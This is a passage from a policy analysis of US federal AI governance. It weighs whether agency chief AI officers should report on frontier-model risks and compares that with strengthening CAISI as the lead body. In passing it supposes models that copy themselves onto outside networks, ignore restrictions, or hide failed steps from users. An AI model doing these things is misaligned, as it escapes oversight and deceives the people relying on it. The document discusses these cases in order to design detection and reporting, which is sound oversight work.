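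All four shares are far too high as estimates for a real developer. Several developers compete for the money, and much of it goes to contractors and other technology companies. In their 2024 research, Denford and colleagues noticed Booz Allen Hamilton, Palantir and Accenture Federal Services entering the market. These companies may pay a frontier developer for access to its model, but they keep the rest of the money.

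The potential value, $91.8 billion, is much larger, but agencies may never spend most of it, and nearly all of it is the Defense Department's. The purchasing rules don't cover the department's national security systems, where the latest presidential instructions call for deeper partnerships with AI companies, according to *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

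Civilian agencies probably couldn't use the threat of lost sales to make a developer hold back a profitable model. But purchasing terms are a reasonable way to obtain test results, which might not take much leverage. A developer that has already tested its model for dangerous abilities can easily share the results, and may value the government's approval more than its money.

Buying power can also work against safety when the customer wants fewer restrictions. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic arose because the company refused to let the department use its tools for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. As Denford and colleagues describe it, the Pentagon's response effectively ended Anthropic's work for the rest of the government too. If purchasing became the main way to govern frontier models, the result would depend heavily on what the largest buyer wanted.

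### A wider job at a few agencies

Most agencies have no special knowledge of weapons or attacks on infrastructure, but a few do. The government could leave the post unchanged at the Education Department and expand it at departments like Energy and Homeland Security. There, the CAIO might write a yearly assessment of how frontier models affect the threats the department already handles, whether or not the department uses those models.

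A department's secretary could probably assign work on catastrophic risk to the chief AI officer (CAIO) on their own authority. OMB's rules set a CAIO's minimum duties and don't forbid others. A presidential order would make the assignment harder for the next secretary to drop. Congress would have to act only if the officer needed new powers over companies, such as the power to demand test results.

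Three officials come closest to being precedents. Helena Fu, the Energy Department's deputy CAIO and head of its emerging technologies office, was previously director for technology and national security at the White House National Security Council, according to GovCIO Media. She therefore has both responsibility for her department's AI and experience with threats unrelated to that AI.

But this is mostly particular to Fu, because OMB's rules don't connect her two jobs and a successor might hold only one of them. The department's wider AI portfolio belongs to Dario Gil, the under secretary for science, who leads its work on AI, quantum and advanced computing.

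Lisa Einstein became the first CAIO of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in August 2024. She had led its AI work since 2023 as senior adviser for AI, and was also executive director of its Cybersecurity Advisory Committee. GovCIO Media describes her as working to make security a priority in the development and deployment of AI tools. CISA exists to protect other people's systems, so a CAIO with that interest has an obvious reason to look beyond the agency's own software. She resigned in February 2025, after only six months in the post.

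Biden's order gave the Homeland Security Department several of its main tasks on catastrophic risk, but the job description of the department's CAIO under Biden, Eric Hysen, covered only the department's own use of AI. He is therefore a weaker precedent for extending the post than the department's tasks suggest. GovCIO Media & Research's *The CAIOs Leading Responsible AI Development Across Government* describes his job as overseeing the purchase and use of AI, including facial recognition, and promoting innovation and safety "within the agency". His successor, Antoine McCord, had a similar remit.

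The Homeland Security example points to a difficulty with this option, because a department that handles such threats already has specialists in them. At Energy, the people who maintain the country's nuclear weapons also test models for nuclear risk. A chief AI officer, whose job is to approve uses such as chatbot pilots, is unlikely to add much to what they know about warheads.

The CAIO might instead contribute knowledge of how models behave in daily use, such as how often an agent ignores a restriction. That would help a weapons specialist judge whether a model's safeguards are likely to hold. But an occasional meeting could achieve much of this, so the case for a formal change is modest. The case is strongest at CISA, because a model that misbehaves on the agency's own network is also evidence about what could happen at a power company.

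### The council as a channel

The CAIO Council could pass what the officers know to whichever body leads on frontier risks. Each agency would bring its unusual cases to the council, whose staff would look for patterns and send the lead body a regular summary. The lead body could also send warnings back through the council.

This might not require a new memorandum. According to the CAIO Council, its chair can designate other agencies and ex officio members, so the chair could give CAISI a seat. Making the reports compulsory would take an instruction from OMB.

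The council has some practical weaknesses. It is temporary, and only officers from the largest agencies have to belong. Its listed leader, Gregory Barbaccia, was due to leave the government's top IT job at the end of August 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Greg Barbaccia to leave federal CIO role at end of August*).

Speed is a bigger problem. If a model were copying itself onto outside networks, the response shouldn't have to wait for a committee of officials with other jobs to share what they know. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) recommends that the government set up a hotline whose staff can recognise an AI emergency, create a unit to coordinate departments and alert national security advisers, and run regular drills.

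The council couldn't replace any of that, and it doesn't have to. Officers could use a hotline for urgent cases and the council for odd cases that accumulate slowly. This would work only if officers knew which cases were urgent, so they would need some training and a clear list of triggers.

### Promoting AI and warning about it

All four options rely on an official whose job is partly to get people to use more AI. That official may not be the best person to warn that a model is dangerous.

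Congress faced a similar problem with nuclear power. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted the industry and regulated its safety, and critics argued that the promotion weakened the regulation. In 1974 Congress passed a law that abolished the commission, gave regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and moved research and development to a separate agency, which later became part of the Energy Department.

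The comparison supports keeping chief AI officers out of decisions about which frontier models are safe enough to release. An official who had spent two years persuading colleagues to adopt a model would find it awkward to rule that the model was too dangerous, especially if the official was judged by how much AI the agency deployed.

The comparison with the Atomic Energy Commission less clearly rules out a duty to report. The Commission could license a reactor or refuse to, whereas a CAIO who reports a fault only gives someone else information to judge. The CAIO would still have a conflict of interest, because officers learn most about the models their agency relies on, and reporting a fault in one of those could embarrass the agency or delay a favourite project. A CAIO has little reason to hide bad news about a model the agency doesn't use, but also has no special information about it.

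OMB could reduce the problem by leaving the officer less discretion. It could define the events that agencies must report, set a deadline, and let any employee report directly to CAISI. An officer who withheld a case would then risk CAISI hearing about it from someone else. The tools, staff and authority that Jules Polonetsky called for in Axios would help an honest officer report more, but they wouldn't change what the officer's boss rewards.

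A lead body can have the same conflict. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which promotes American business, and the administration put "innovation" in the center's name. Moving the work on catastrophic risk to CAISI would separate it from agencies' pressure to deploy AI but would not make it fully independent.

### Expertise and accountability

*A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, explains why testing a frontier model for catastrophic abilities is difficult and sometimes secret. Some tests require full access to a model's weights, so the government would have to run the model on its own computers, where a foreign state might try to steal it. Others use very sensitive information, such as data on nuclear weapons design. The memo therefore calls for a facility cut off from outside networks and secure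 enough to resist attacks by other countries.

It would make no sense to build that at a hundred agencies, or to give a hundred CAIOs the clearances to use it. There wouldn't be enough money either. The average request for a CAIO's office for fiscal year 2025 was $270,000. Even if a hundred agencies each received that amount, the total would be $27 million a year, less than half the lowest budget in the memo for a single centre.

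Technical staff are probably scarcer than money. The government lost some of its technical specialists in the firings and resignations of 2025, which shrank the federal workforce by about 250,000 people, according to Brookings. The Federal News Network commentary *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026) argues that any collective action on AI has to include rebuilding the government's expertise.

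The shortage of money and experts is a very strong argument against making CAIOs assess frontier models. It is a much weaker argument against the reporting duty, because an officer doesn't need a clearance to forward a log file. Purchasing terms fall somewhere between the two, because adding a clause to a contract takes no special expertise but understanding the resulting test results does.

The other worry is that no officer would feel responsible for catastrophic risk, because it would be only a small part of each one's job. If four agencies noticed that the same model hides failed steps from its users, each officer might assume that another had reported it or that the developer already knew.

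Wasil and colleagues recommend clearer delegation because AI risks could cut across departments' traditional boundaries. In one of their scenarios, employees at a developer fear that a new system threatens national security but don't know whom in the government to tell. Adding a hundred officials with AI risk in their job descriptions could make that confusion worse.

The solution is to separate the duty to pass on a warning from the duty to act on it. In aviation, one of Ortega's models, a federal body investigates accidents, another changes the rules afterwards, and an airline that reports a fault doesn't become responsible for either task. CAIOs could likewise be responsible only for passing on warnings. The rules would have to name one body that must act on those warnings, because otherwise more reporting would mostly add paperwork.

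### One lead body instead

The main alternative is to strengthen CAISI and leave the CAIO post roughly as it is. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, recommends that the government make CAISI its centre of technical expertise on AI and the interagency lead for AI risks, and give it enough money for both jobs. None of the recommendations in the report's summary gives chief AI officers a role.

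CNAS argues that a handful of companies have most of the expertise in advanced AI, but that they lack the government's knowledge of national security and have little commercial reason to manage risks to the country. It also expects voluntary information sharing to become less reliable as the companies have more to lose from openness. It therefore wants the White House science office to work with CAISI on a plan for compulsory sharing and testing, in case the voluntary system fails.

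This design would partly divide leadership. A separate working group, led jointly by the White House science office and the National Security Council, would coordinate national security policy and report regularly to Congress. CNAS also wants AI companies and experts to help update CISA's incident response playbooks. CAISI would mainly be responsible for knowing how dangerous the models are, while other officials would make many of the decisions. That division seems sensible, though it might still be unclear to a president who was in charge.

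The Federation of American Scientists' memo is more ambitious and includes a price. It would expand CAISI into "CAISI+", with 80 to 150 technical staff. The memo estimates:

- $155 million to $275 million to set it up
- $67 million to $155 million a year to run it
- 128 to 512 advanced AI chips for its secure computers, far fewer than developers use to train a frontier model

CAISI's budget was about $10 million a year in mid-2025, so it would have to grow roughly 7 to 15 times. Even the high end of that range would equal only about 5% of what agencies obligate each year for AI contracts. Britain gave its equivalent body £100 million (about $125 million) in initial funding.

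The memo also proposes making the director of CAISI+, by statute, the principal adviser on AI risks to the president and the National Security Council. In an emergency, the director could put a warning in the president's daily intelligence briefing or call a meeting of the council's senior committees. A CAIO with the same warning would have to go through the agency head, who might have other priorities.

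It would be unusual for the head of an office inside a standards agency to summon the government's top security officials, who might resist. More fundamentally, the new powers are mostly to test and warn. For anything stronger, such as demanding documents or access to a model, the memo proposes that the White House examine existing laws and tell Congress what is missing. CAISI+ could therefore be excellent at identifying dangerous models and still depend on others to act on its findings.

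Both plans are partly out of date because the NSA and Clayton's task force are now responsible for some of the work. The memo's aim of having CAISI+ fully running by early 2027 now looks unrealistic. But no government body has a duty to assess models for biological risk or loss of control, and CAISI is a plausible candidate for both.

A single lead is clearly better than a hundred CAIOs at testing models, handling secrets and warning the president. But it is worse placed to see how models behave in everyday government work, because agencies encounter cases that its planned tests don't cover. The reporting duty therefore fits well with the CNAS and Federation of American Scientists plans, though neither relies on it. Officers would report what they observed, and CAISI would interpret those reports.

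OMB could add a reporting duty when it next updates the CAIO memorandum, which it must do by April 2027. But an office with $10 million a year would struggle to read reports from every agency on top of testing new models, so Congress would need to increase the recipient's funding before OMB adds the duty, or at least at the same time.
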